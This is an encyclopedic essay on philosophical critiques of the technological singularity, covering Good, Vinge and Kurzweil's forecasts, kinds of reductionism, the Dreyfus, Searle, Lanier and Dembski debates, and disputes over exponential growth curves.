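# Philosophical critiques of the technological singularity and its reductionist assumptions

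## The singularity claim and what critics mean by reductionism

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which self-improving machines advance beyond human understanding and control. According to the singularity hypothesis, machine intelligence will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. Most versions of the hypothesis include superintelligence as a step towards this point. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In the hopeful versions, superintelligence, or people who have merged with it, will end disease, poverty and death.

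Critics of the singularity idea come from philosophy, computer science, economics and theology, and they often call it reductionist. They mean, roughly, that its supporters treat something complicated, such as a mind or a human life, as nothing more than something simpler. But the word covers several charges, and a charge that would refute the promise of immortality may not affect the forecast of runaway machines. The people who developed the idea also made different claims.

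### How the idea took shape

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial essay by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage does not discuss thinking machines, and because Ulam was paraphrasing, it is unknown whether von Neumann used the phrase himself. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite.

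The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the singularity claim. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of humanity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the core of Good's better-known 1965 argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided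 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

A machine defined as better than humans at everything is also better at designing machines. The definition does not settle how large the later gains will be, since each improved designer might find the next improvement harder to make. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

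In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the power of computers with that of the brain and predicted that hardware fit for human-level intelligence would exist before 2010. After that, he expected machines to improve themselves and people to move their minds into machines, a process now known as uploading. Ten years after the book, he predicted human-level AI for 2040. Unlike Good's argument, Moravec's programme required a measure of the brain's power in calculations and a way for a person to leave the brain behind.

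Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made the word "singularity" famous. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The essay that spread was a talk he gave ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the human user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Three of the four relied on steady growth in computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

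Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed, and he suspected that von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress, speeded up. With it, the old models of the future would stop working, possibly within days or weeks. Vinge's account, one of the idea's founding texts, also made the forecast conditional on a disputed view of the mind. He accepted that there might never be a singularity if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose had a sound case against machine minds. The same was true if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

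The inventor Ray Kurzweil attached dates to these ideas. In 2005 he loosely defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly (quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145*, 2011). His predictions in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) are much more specific. They rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil put the computing power of the whole brain at about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and expected that much to cost around $1,000 by 2020. He expected brain scanning to reveal how the brain works, with working models of every region by the mid-2020s, and human-level AI to follow by the end of that decade. Machines with access to their own design would then redesign themselves in shorter and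 shorter cycles, until unenhanced people could no longer follow. He predicted this would happen in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions the choice of a billion. If the singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should arrive when hardware passes that figure, or why the changes Kurzweil forecasts for the early 2030s would not already count as a profound disruption. The number could serve as an upper bound, a size by which something drastic should have happened, but it is harder to read as a threshold.

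Kurzweil has kept to his dates. On the radio programme Science Friday he traced the 2029 forecast back to 1999, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he repeats the 2045 date and says the world is on schedule. As evidence, he reports that a dollar by then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. If that figure is for 2023, computing power per dollar doubled about every sixteen months. In 2005 he had said that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, which would have meant a factor of about 260,000 over eighteen years.

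### Three claims under one name

People who argue about "the singularity" can easily mean different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that three schools of thought were being mixed into "Singularity paste". He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, where he placed Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The school's strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive.

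Vinge's school, the event horizon, starts from the thought that every advance so far came from human brains, and that a world with smarter minds in it will differ in kind. In its strong form the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what a smarter mind would do you would have to be that smart yourself. Yudkowsky's illustration was Deep Blue, the chess computer: to know where it would move, you must play at its level. (One can still predict that it will win, which suggests that even a real horizon would hide less than everything.)

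The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In its strong form, the claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone contains more than a hundred improvements, and growth continues until it reaches a physical limit.

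The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because it assumes that progress will continue at a human pace once machines do the inventing. Someone who holds that the future is absolutely unpredictable also cannot consistently claim that intelligence will surge to its physical limits.

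His scheme sorts claims better than people, because one person can make more than one kind of claim. Kurzweil extrapolates dates from curves, but he also describes a cycle of self-redesign and compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, adding that people can still draw useful conclusions about what lies beyond it. Vinge proclaimed unpredictability but also gave a date range. The term is still used loosely. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described one long exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is accelerating change and not what Vinge meant by the word. These differences matter a good deal to critics, because a proof that the hardware curves must flatten would damage Kurzweil's dates but not Good's argument, which contains no curve.

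### The growth claim and the promise

All three schools make claims about growth or its consequences, but the end of ageing and death is a further promise that needs separate support. According to the website for Kurzweil's book, human ageing and illness "will be reversed", world hunger and poverty "will be solved", and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) will ultimately turn even death into "a soluble problem". These changes are supposed to come from three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Robots the size of blood cells would destroy pathogens and correct errors in DNA. Later, billions of them would scan a person's brain from inside, so that the person could keep a backup of it and perhaps run it on faster hardware.

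None of this follows from an intelligence explosion. In 1959 Good left open both utopia and extermination, and Vinge listed physical extinction among the possible results. Vinge mentioned immortality only when imagining that humanity's most extravagant hopes came true. The promise also assumes that the new intelligence will serve human beings, that ageing and poverty are problems more intelligence can solve, and, where backups are involved, that the person restored on new hardware is the same person who was backed up.

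The promise does not strictly depend on the growth claim either. Kurzweil expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s and be able to overcome most major diseases by then, well before any superintelligence. That forecast failed, but this is not evidence against Good's argument.

### Kinds of reductionism

Philosophers distinguish several kinds of reductionism, and critics of the singularity do not always say which kind they have in mind.

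Ontological reductionism is a claim about what exists. It holds that a thing is nothing over and above something simpler, as a traffic jam is nothing over and above the cars, drivers and road that make it up.

Explanatory reductionism is the view that facts about the simpler thing fully explain the larger one. This works well for a bicycle's gears, since anyone who knows the sizes of the cogs and wheels can work out why a low gear makes a hill easier. But facts about engines don't explain a traffic jam at half past eight, which happens because of when schools and offices open. So a person can accept an ontological reduction and still reject the explanatory one.

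Methodological reductionism is the advice to investigate a whole by taking it apart and studying the pieces. A mechanic working on a car that will not start tests the battery, then the starter motor, then the fuel pump. She can do this without any theory of what a car ultimately is.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used "greedy reductionism" as a pejorative term for explanations that skip whole levels of organisation to reach the lowest one quickly. For example, explaining a shop's Sunday closing by the chemistry of the shopkeeper's brain leaves out law, custom and wages, even though the chemistry is real. Dennett supported reduction in which each level of explanation rests on the one beneath it, with no miracles and no levels skipped. A critic can therefore accuse a singularity writer of greedy reductionism while agreeing that minds are entirely physical.

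### The four alleged reductions

Criticisms of the singularity fall into four groups, based on what the critic thinks has been reduced and to what. This grouping is meant to organize the material and doesn't come from any one critic. The middle column gives only the kind of reductionism usually at issue.

| Alleged reduction | Kind mainly at issue | Singularity claim it would support |
|---|---|---|
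| Mind to computation | Ontological | Machines can equal human minds, by 2029 on Kurzweil's dates |
| Person to pattern | Ontological | People can survive death through backups or uploading |
| Intelligence to a single quantity | Explanatory | Intelligence can explode, and a forecaster can date the result |
| Human goods and social problems to technical ones | Methodological, or greedy | Better technology will end ageing, poverty and death |

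Kurzweil's 2024 text shows the reduction of mind to computation most plainly. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* quotes a passage in which he suggests that consciousness likely stems from the complex way the brain arranges information. The material therefore need not matter, much as a picture file looks the same from a floppy disk or a memory stick. Good's argument requires only that a machine can do what a human designer does, whether or not it experiences anything. Kurzweil's survival plan also depends on the claim about consciousness, because a backup without any experience would be of little use to its owner.

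The picture file also illustrates the reduction of a person to a pattern. Kurzweil's patternism is the view that a person is a pattern of information that can survive a change of material. This view goes beyond the claim about minds, since somebody might grant that a computer running a copy of your brain would be conscious but deny that it would be you.

The assumption that intelligence is a single quantity is easier to miss because it is implicit in the wording. The phrase "a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence" makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts. The chain reaction also requires a scale on which to compare improvements "of similar size." Good's wording commits him to less, because a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity is more intelligent on any scale. But how far each successor surpasses the last is still a question of amounts.

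Critics who say Kurzweil reduces human goods and social problems to technical ones can point to the prologue of his 2005 book. He says there that he believes an idea exists that will overcome any difficulty, whether in business, health, relationships or society at large, and that people can find it. An idea need not be technical, so the passage alone does not show this reduction. The website's list is stronger evidence, since it includes hunger and poverty alongside ageing among the problems the coming technology will solve. According to The New Republic, humanist critics see hubris in attempts to engineer a way out of social crises and the human condition.

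A writer can accept some of the four claims without the others, as Vinge more or less did. He expected computers to wake up, which commits him to something like the claim about minds, but he was uneasy about endless survival. He thought a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person, while one that did grow might end up with little fellow-feeling for its original self.

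## Is a mind only computation? The critics of 1965 to 2002

Vinge conceded that the singularity might never happen if John Searle's case against machine minds was sound. In 1980 Searle published that case, which denied that thinking is a kind of computation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had begun to deny this in 1965, when a well-known chess program could lose to a child.

Dreyfus thought that digital computers would never be able to do many of the things people do. Searle supposed, for the sake of argument, that they would do all of them, but argued that they still wouldn't understand any of it. Later critics often treated these two claims as one.

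### Dreyfus on rules and relevance

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked Dreyfus to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared these predictions with the results. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. A computer's proof about isosceles triangles, widely admired as new, was about sixteen centuries old. In translation and problem solving, he found quick success on easy cases but little progress after that.

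Dreyfus blamed researchers' assumption that human thinking consists of separate steps performed on definite pieces of information, so that their job was only to find the steps. He tested this assumption against a chess player's spoken commentary. The player first notices that an opposing rook has no defender, and only then works through the moves that might exploit it. A computer can work through the moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but this doesn't explain how the player noticed the rook. Newell and Simon themselves thought that a person considers fewer than a hundred positions per move, far too few to have checked every piece and its possible defenders first. And if the player had done the checking unconsciously, it would be odd for him to then switch to a slow and clumsy conscious method. Dreyfus concluded that cues from the whole board stay at the edge of a player's attention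 and make one corner of the board look interesting.

The difficulty is worse outside chess, because nobody can list everything that might matter. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program would never finish examining every fact of this kind, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would catch. Dreyfus argued that adding a second program to pick out the relevant facts doesn't help, because that program needs its own way of telling which facts are relevant, and so on without end.

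In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus distinguished four assumptions: that the brain works like a set of switches, that the mind applies rules to bits of information, that people can state all their knowledge formally, and that the world consists of independent facts. Over time he gave more weight to skill. For example, a learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor told her. Years later she changes gear by the sound of the engine, but if asked for the rule, she will probably give the one she learned as a beginner.

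According to Brey (2001), Newell and Simon criticised the RAND report vigorously. The MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert replied with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), which made fun of Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. By then an MIT program, Mac Hack, had beaten Dreyfus at chess.

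These jokes were partly serious, because Dreyfus had made claims that a working machine would disprove. He wrote that digital computers had no prospect of translating between natural languages, solving riddles or recognizing distorted patterns, and that progress on these tasks would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle's argument needs no predictions about what machines can do. He imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He has a book of rules that tells him which symbols to pass back in response to which shapes, and the rules are so good that his answers look just like a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. Yet he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so running the program can't be what makes a computer understand Chinese either. The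 argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form, that is, by their syntax.
2. A mind has contents: its thoughts are about things. This is semantics.
3. Syntax is not by itself enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

Searle uses the Chinese room to make the third premise convincing. He stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so the thought experiment does not show that they would be bad.

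In April 1999, John Searle applied his Chinese room argument to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in "I Married a Computer", a review for The New York Review of Books. He accepted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's forecasts of what computers would be able to do. He then adapted the room to Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess. A man who had never heard of chess, he argued, could win by following Deep Blue's rules without knowing whether the symbols stood for chess moves or dance steps.

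Searle thought Kurzweil had confused simulating a process with duplicating it. A perfect computer model of the stomach would not digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a model of the brain to be conscious. He also claimed that computation exists only relative to an observer. A pocket calculator is a circuit with changing voltages, which count as adding two and two only because people interpret them that way. If so, being a computer cannot be a physical fact about the brain in the way that being made of tissue is. Searle still considered the mind part of nature. He called the brain a biological machine and saw no objection in principle to building an artificial one from other materials, provided that it had the same power to cause consciousness.

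The New York Review of Books printed Kurzweil's reply with Searle's answer in May. Kurzweil made what philosophers call the systems reply, which holds that the man in the room is only the processor and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes he would have to keep. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," Kurzweil wrote. Searle answered that the man has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and that if he can't, the whole computer can't either. In 1980 Searle had also suggested letting the man memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the entire system is inside him.

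Searle's inference that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't is weak, since a whole often has properties its parts lack. Searle can block the systems reply by insisting that syntax alone never produces semantics, but the room was meant to support that premise. Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point in *Scientific American* in 1990 with the example of a man waving a magnet in a dark room. He produces electromagnetic waves but no visible light because he is waving far too slowly, and he would be wrong to infer that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. Kurzweil noted that the man in the Chinese Room would need millions of years to answer a question, which may be a reason to distrust intuitions about what is happening in the room.

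Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, attributed the whole dispute to a gap between the intuitions of Western philosophy of mind and what the new sciences of mind had learned. But Searle had the stronger argument in the exchange about stomachs. Kurzweil correctly pointed out that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and that implants already replace parts of the brain's function in deafness and Parkinson's disease. These examples concern hardware, since the artificial stomach works because it does the right things to food, but Kurzweil's book had claimed that people will be "software, not hardware".

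A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, has a more direct answer. Simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A simulated addition, for example, yields a real sum, and minds may be more like arithmetic than digestion. The philosopher David Chalmers and others have also answered the claim that what a circuit computes depends on the observer. They reply that a circuit runs a given program only if its states cause one another in the pattern that the program lays down, which is not up to an observer. These replies don't prove that the right program would be conscious, but they leave the possibility open, which Searle did not want to concede.

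Searle and Kurzweil each thought the other was the reductionist. Searle accused Kurzweil of reducing people to programs. When Searle traced consciousness to specific biological processes, Kurzweil asked, "Now who is being the reductionist here?" By the distinctions in the previous section, both are probably right, because each holds that the mind is nothing over and above something simpler, though they disagree about what that simpler thing is.

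The philosopher Edward Feser later used an older version of the objection against Kurzweil's theory that the mind is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. In *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, published in First Things, Feser argued that patterns never determine their own meaning. A cluster of neurons or circuits that fires at the letters P, E, A, R might represent the fruit, the word, or some shapes that look like the word. Adding clusters only adds more patterns to interpret. Feser concludes from this that concepts are not material. He acknowledges that some materialists accept the ambiguity and conclude that human thoughts have no fully determinate content either.

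### Lanier and the software that does not keep up

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked from inside the industry. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to a set of beliefs that he found among his colleagues:

1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
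3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or is an unimportant side effect.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will speed up the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon transform life on Earth, perhaps around 2020.

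The first two beliefs are sweeping ontological or explanatory reductions. Lanier admitted that his dislike of them was partly a matter of taste, and he described his refusal to treat computers as fellow beings as a kind of faith. His case against the last belief is about engineering, and he asked readers to judge it separately.

Lanier observed that hardware improves exponentially and software doesn't. His laptop of about 1990 took an hour to index his files for searching. His laptop of 2000 was far faster, but it had to run overnight to do the same job. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and for many procedures, doubling the data much more than doubles the work. Programs also accumulate old code that people are afraid to replace, and they break under conditions to which a natural system would adapt. Somebody would first have to write the software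 for a machine that could design its successor, and Lanier saw no sign that people could.

He also distrusted apparent successes, because a computer may pass for human when people have lowered themselves to its level. His example was Americans who borrow money they don't need because credit-rating programs reward it.

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that software was also improving exponentially, only more slowly. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, and processing power per dollar every year. As evidence, he said three or four people on his staff could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If "a few months" means three, productivity rose about thirteenfold. Doubling every six years would have raised it eighteenfold, so his estimate roughly fits his anecdote. He also concedes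 a good deal to Lanier, because on these figures productivity rises 32-fold over thirty years while computing power per dollar rises a billionfold.

Kurzweil, however, did not think anyone would have to program intelligence line by line. Researchers would copy the brain's methods as scanning revealed them and use programs that organise themselves in response to data. By his estimate, the human genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet the brain that grows from it has a hundred trillion connections. A short set of instructions can produce something very complicated if much of the complexity comes from experience.

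Kurzweil has turned out to be more nearly right on this point, though not about the brain scans. Lanier had made fun of colleagues who expected a neural network to grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. Neural networks trained on huge quantities of text did become able to write software, though their designers did not build them by reverse engineering the brain region by region. But Lanier's doubt was that Moore's law could overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and the progress did require such achievements, including better network designs and training methods, as well as faster chips.

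### Organisms, patterns and the first person

Kurzweil met a different group of opponents in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a collection that grew out of a conference session. Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021) places the session at Lake Tahoe in the autumn of 1998. The Discovery Institute, the main promoter of intelligent design (the claim that living things show the work of a designer), published the collection. Two contributors, the biochemist Michael Denton and the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, were associated with the institute.

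Denton argued that organisms are not machines. The parts of an organism shape one another and depend on the whole, whereas the wheels of a watch can be made separately and are the same in or out of the watch. His example was the protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated form. The position of each part of the chain depends on all the others, so nobody can work out the shape by studying the parts one at a time and combining the results. Denton thought that if this method fails even for a protein, engineers had little hope of using it to build a brain.

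Kurzweil replied that Denton had described the machines of the time correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. He argued that engineers are not confined to modular designs, since they can study how organisms organise themselves and use the same principles.

Protein folding has since become a good test of the argument. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system built by Google's DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods determine them. It learned from the known structures and sequences of other proteins, and it takes account of the whole chain at once. So Denton was right that the parts depend on one another, but a computer could still predict the result. Computers can produce other emergent behavior too. If a traffic engineer programs a few hundred simulated cars to keep their distance and brake late, a jam will appear that she never programmed.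 Denton could still say that AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining it, and so keep his objection to explanatory reduction. But to answer Kurzweil, he needed to show that such things are impossible to build.

Dembski argued that Kurzweil reduces the mind to matter, and a spiritual being to a computational one, because materialism rules out any alternative in advance. Kurzweil replied that Dembski was thinking of simple, predictable machines and that complex systems behave differently. He added that he would like to know where to get Dembski's extra-material ingredient if it really enhances intelligence.

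Dembski, in *The Primacy of the First Person*, answered that Kurzweil already had the ingredient he wanted, because it was the "I" that wanted it. He denied having assumed that machines must be modular. He accepted that complex systems have emergent properties, but rejected the claim that a mind is one of them. Kurzweil had written that we directly experience the patterns underlying things, and Dembski asked who "we" are. If a person is also a pattern, he argued, there are only patterns interpreting other patterns, and nobody for whom they mean anything. He compared the brain to a book, which is informative only when someone reads it. He added that even if every state of a brain corresponded to a state of a computer, the two might have different abilities. Matching spoken words to written words, for example, doesn't explain how either communicates.

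Functionalists answer that brains are physical systems too. No single neuron has a first-person point of view, so if a point of view cannot arise from parts that lack one, brains don't have minds any more than computers do. Kurzweil had made much the same argument against Searle. A mailing-list post by Amara Angelica (2001) quotes his claim that the Chinese Room argument, applied to the brain, would imply that the brain has no understanding. Searle could reply that brains do more than shuffle symbols. Dembski accepted the consequence, holding that the brain doesn't think by itself and that something immaterial reads it. His position is consistent, but he didn't explain how something immaterial could read a brain, which is what his opponents had asked.

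Three of the seven steps that Dembski found in Kurzweil's reasoning concern Darwinian evolution, and his objections to those steps contradict nearly all of modern biology. He said his other objections would stand without them. Some of those concerned performance, as he had seen no program that could compose a Chopin prelude from scratch or understand language above the level of a three-year-old.

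### Consciousness, understanding and performance

The critics defended at least three conclusions: machines cannot be conscious, they cannot understand, or they cannot perform as people do. One way to tell which a critic held is to ask how a machine's success at a human task would affect the argument. Dreyfus would have to give up part of his argument if a digital computer translated a novel well. Searle would not, and neither would Feser, who thought that Kurzweil's method could at best simulate a mind. Dembski would have to give up his examples but could keep his argument about the first person.

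The difference matters because Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines perform intelligently. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) notes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent. Vinge therefore conceded too much when he made the whole forecast depend on whether Searle was right.

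The man in Searle's Chinese Room gives perfect answers without understanding Chinese. A critic who accepts Searle's argument therefore needs a separate argument to show that computers will always make foolish mistakes, because their lack of understanding isn't enough to establish it. In everyday life, the inference from a lack of understanding to poor performance is a good one. A student who doesn't understand calculus, for example, will sooner or later get the answers wrong. Kurzweil relied on this inference against Searle when he said that a competent questioner would quickly unmask anything that didn't understand human language.

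A missing ability would stop an intelligence explosion only if AI research needs it and machines can't replace it by other means. A machine that never learned to enjoy a joke, for example, could still design chips. Dreyfus's sense of relevance is a plausible candidate, since much of research consists of seeing what is worth trying.

### Predictions of incapacity

Dreyfus's record is mixed. In 1965 he argued that digital computers could not do tasks such as translation and the recognition of distorted patterns. Ordinary digital computers now do both, but not by the methods he was attacking. Decades of work on explicit rules for meaning and relevance produced little, and the systems that succeeded learn from examples, as Dreyfus said people do. By the late 1980s Dreyfus, writing with his brother Stuart, was contrasting the "rationalist, reductionist" school of symbols and rules with a holistic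 school of AI that was inspired by the brain and relied on statistics.

His mistake, I suspect most readers would now say, lay in a step that looked harmless.

A digital computer works in discrete steps, and Dreyfus inferred that it can use only discrete, explicit pieces of information. But a neural network running on such a computer can store what it has learned implicitly, spread over billions of numbers, none of which stands for a particular fact.

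Dreyfus did not change his mind about AI's prospects. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) applied a phrase from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to hopes for the singularity. The first-step fallacy is to assume that early success begins a continuous path to the goal. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that, by such reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. The warning is sound, and people who extrapolate from benchmark scores should take it seriously. However, it shows only that early success does not guarantee a continuous path, not that there is an obstacle ahead. Dreyfus needed his arguments about relevance to show that. His comparison of AI with alchemy also leaves room for success, since he himself pointed out that physicists did eventually turn lead into gold, once they worked on the nucleus.

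Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith have tried to prove that the gap exists. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they argue roughly as follows. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings. Such systems keep changing, exchange energy with their environment and behave differently in different contexts, so their past is not a representative sample of their future. Mathematics gives no adequate model of such a system. A computer can run only what a person or a training procedure has put into mathematical form. Therefore no computer will have general intelligence.

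One reply is that engineers can match what the brain does without modelling it, just as aircraft designers did not have to model a bird. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this, arguing that human behaviour is hard to model for the same reasons as the system that produces it, and that no set of recorded conversations can prepare a machine for the next one. But if this argument worked, it would also rule out human conversation, because people too have only their past to learn from. How good a model has to be also depends on the task, and people take part in conversations without being able to predict their exact course.

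The first edition, published some months before ChatGPT, also argued that machines would not master human language. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a language model at the same time. When the model was GPT-4.5 playing a persona, they took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Success in five-minute chats does not establish mastery, and Lanier's suspicion about human judges applies, but the result is very different from what one would expect if open conversation were mathematically impossible for machines.

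Two results from 2026 help show how well AI copes with unfamiliar situations. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, released in March, consists of small interactive games whose goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system at the time scored about half a percent. In September the foundation reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up. Unlike Dreyfus's racetrack, these games have fixed rules, so he could have said that they only partly test his point. Actual research is closer to the racetrack. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

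## The dispute over growth curves, 2001 to 2012

Dreyfus warned against treating early success as the start of a continuous path. Kurzweil claimed that the path was continuous and offered as evidence curves that had kept rising for a century or, in one case, since life began. Between 2001 and 2012, critics including a physicist, a biologist, a magazine editor and a co-founder of Microsoft gave reasons to doubt him.

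### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth is a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Computing speed for a given price had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth, because the rate of growth was itself growing exponentially.

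The machines belonged to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then rapidly, and then flattens as the technology nears its limit. But he argued that engineers use the tools from each technology to develop the next, so the overall trend continues. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought chips built in three dimensions would be the sixth technology.

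He supported this with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W increases at a rate proportional to V. It follows that dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, and this gives exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth becomes double exponential. (In the formula Kurzweil printed for this last case, the exponent contains only the square of time, which gives slower growth than a double exponential, but his assumptions do lead to one.)

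The result depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing power adds as much knowledge late as it did early on. If discoveries instead get harder in proportion to how much people already know, the growth rate is cW/W, or c, and knowledge grows in a straight line. The philosopher David Thorstad later raised a similar objection to the intelligence explosion, and economists have tried to measure how much harder discoveries become.

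The double exponential has not lasted, since the sixteen-month doubling time implied by Kurzweil's 2024 figures is longer than a year.

Kurzweil also applied the law to evolution and technology as a whole. He claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as a supposed proof that the singularity is inevitable. But progress in general has no unit comparable to a computer's calculations per second, so it is hard to say how many inventions of 1900 equal one invention of 2000.

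### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

In the formulas below, x is the growing quantity, x<sub>0</sub> is its starting value, t is time, and r and a are constants. K is a ceiling, and T is the date when a hyperbola becomes infinite.

| Shape | Rate of growth | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = rx | x = x<sub>0</sub>e<sup>rt</sup> |
| Logistic | dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) | x = K / (1 + (K/x<sub>0</sub> − 1)e<sup>−rt</sup>) |
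| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = ax<sup>2</sup> | x = 1 / (a(T − t)) |

An exponential quantity doubles at regular intervals. A logistic quantity starts in almost the same way, but its growth slows as it approaches its upper limit, K, which produces an S-curve. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half. These times add up to twenty years, at which point the quantity becomes infinite.

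Only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* criticizes the popular use of the word on these grounds, and Kurzweil agreed that his projected growth rates would stay finite.

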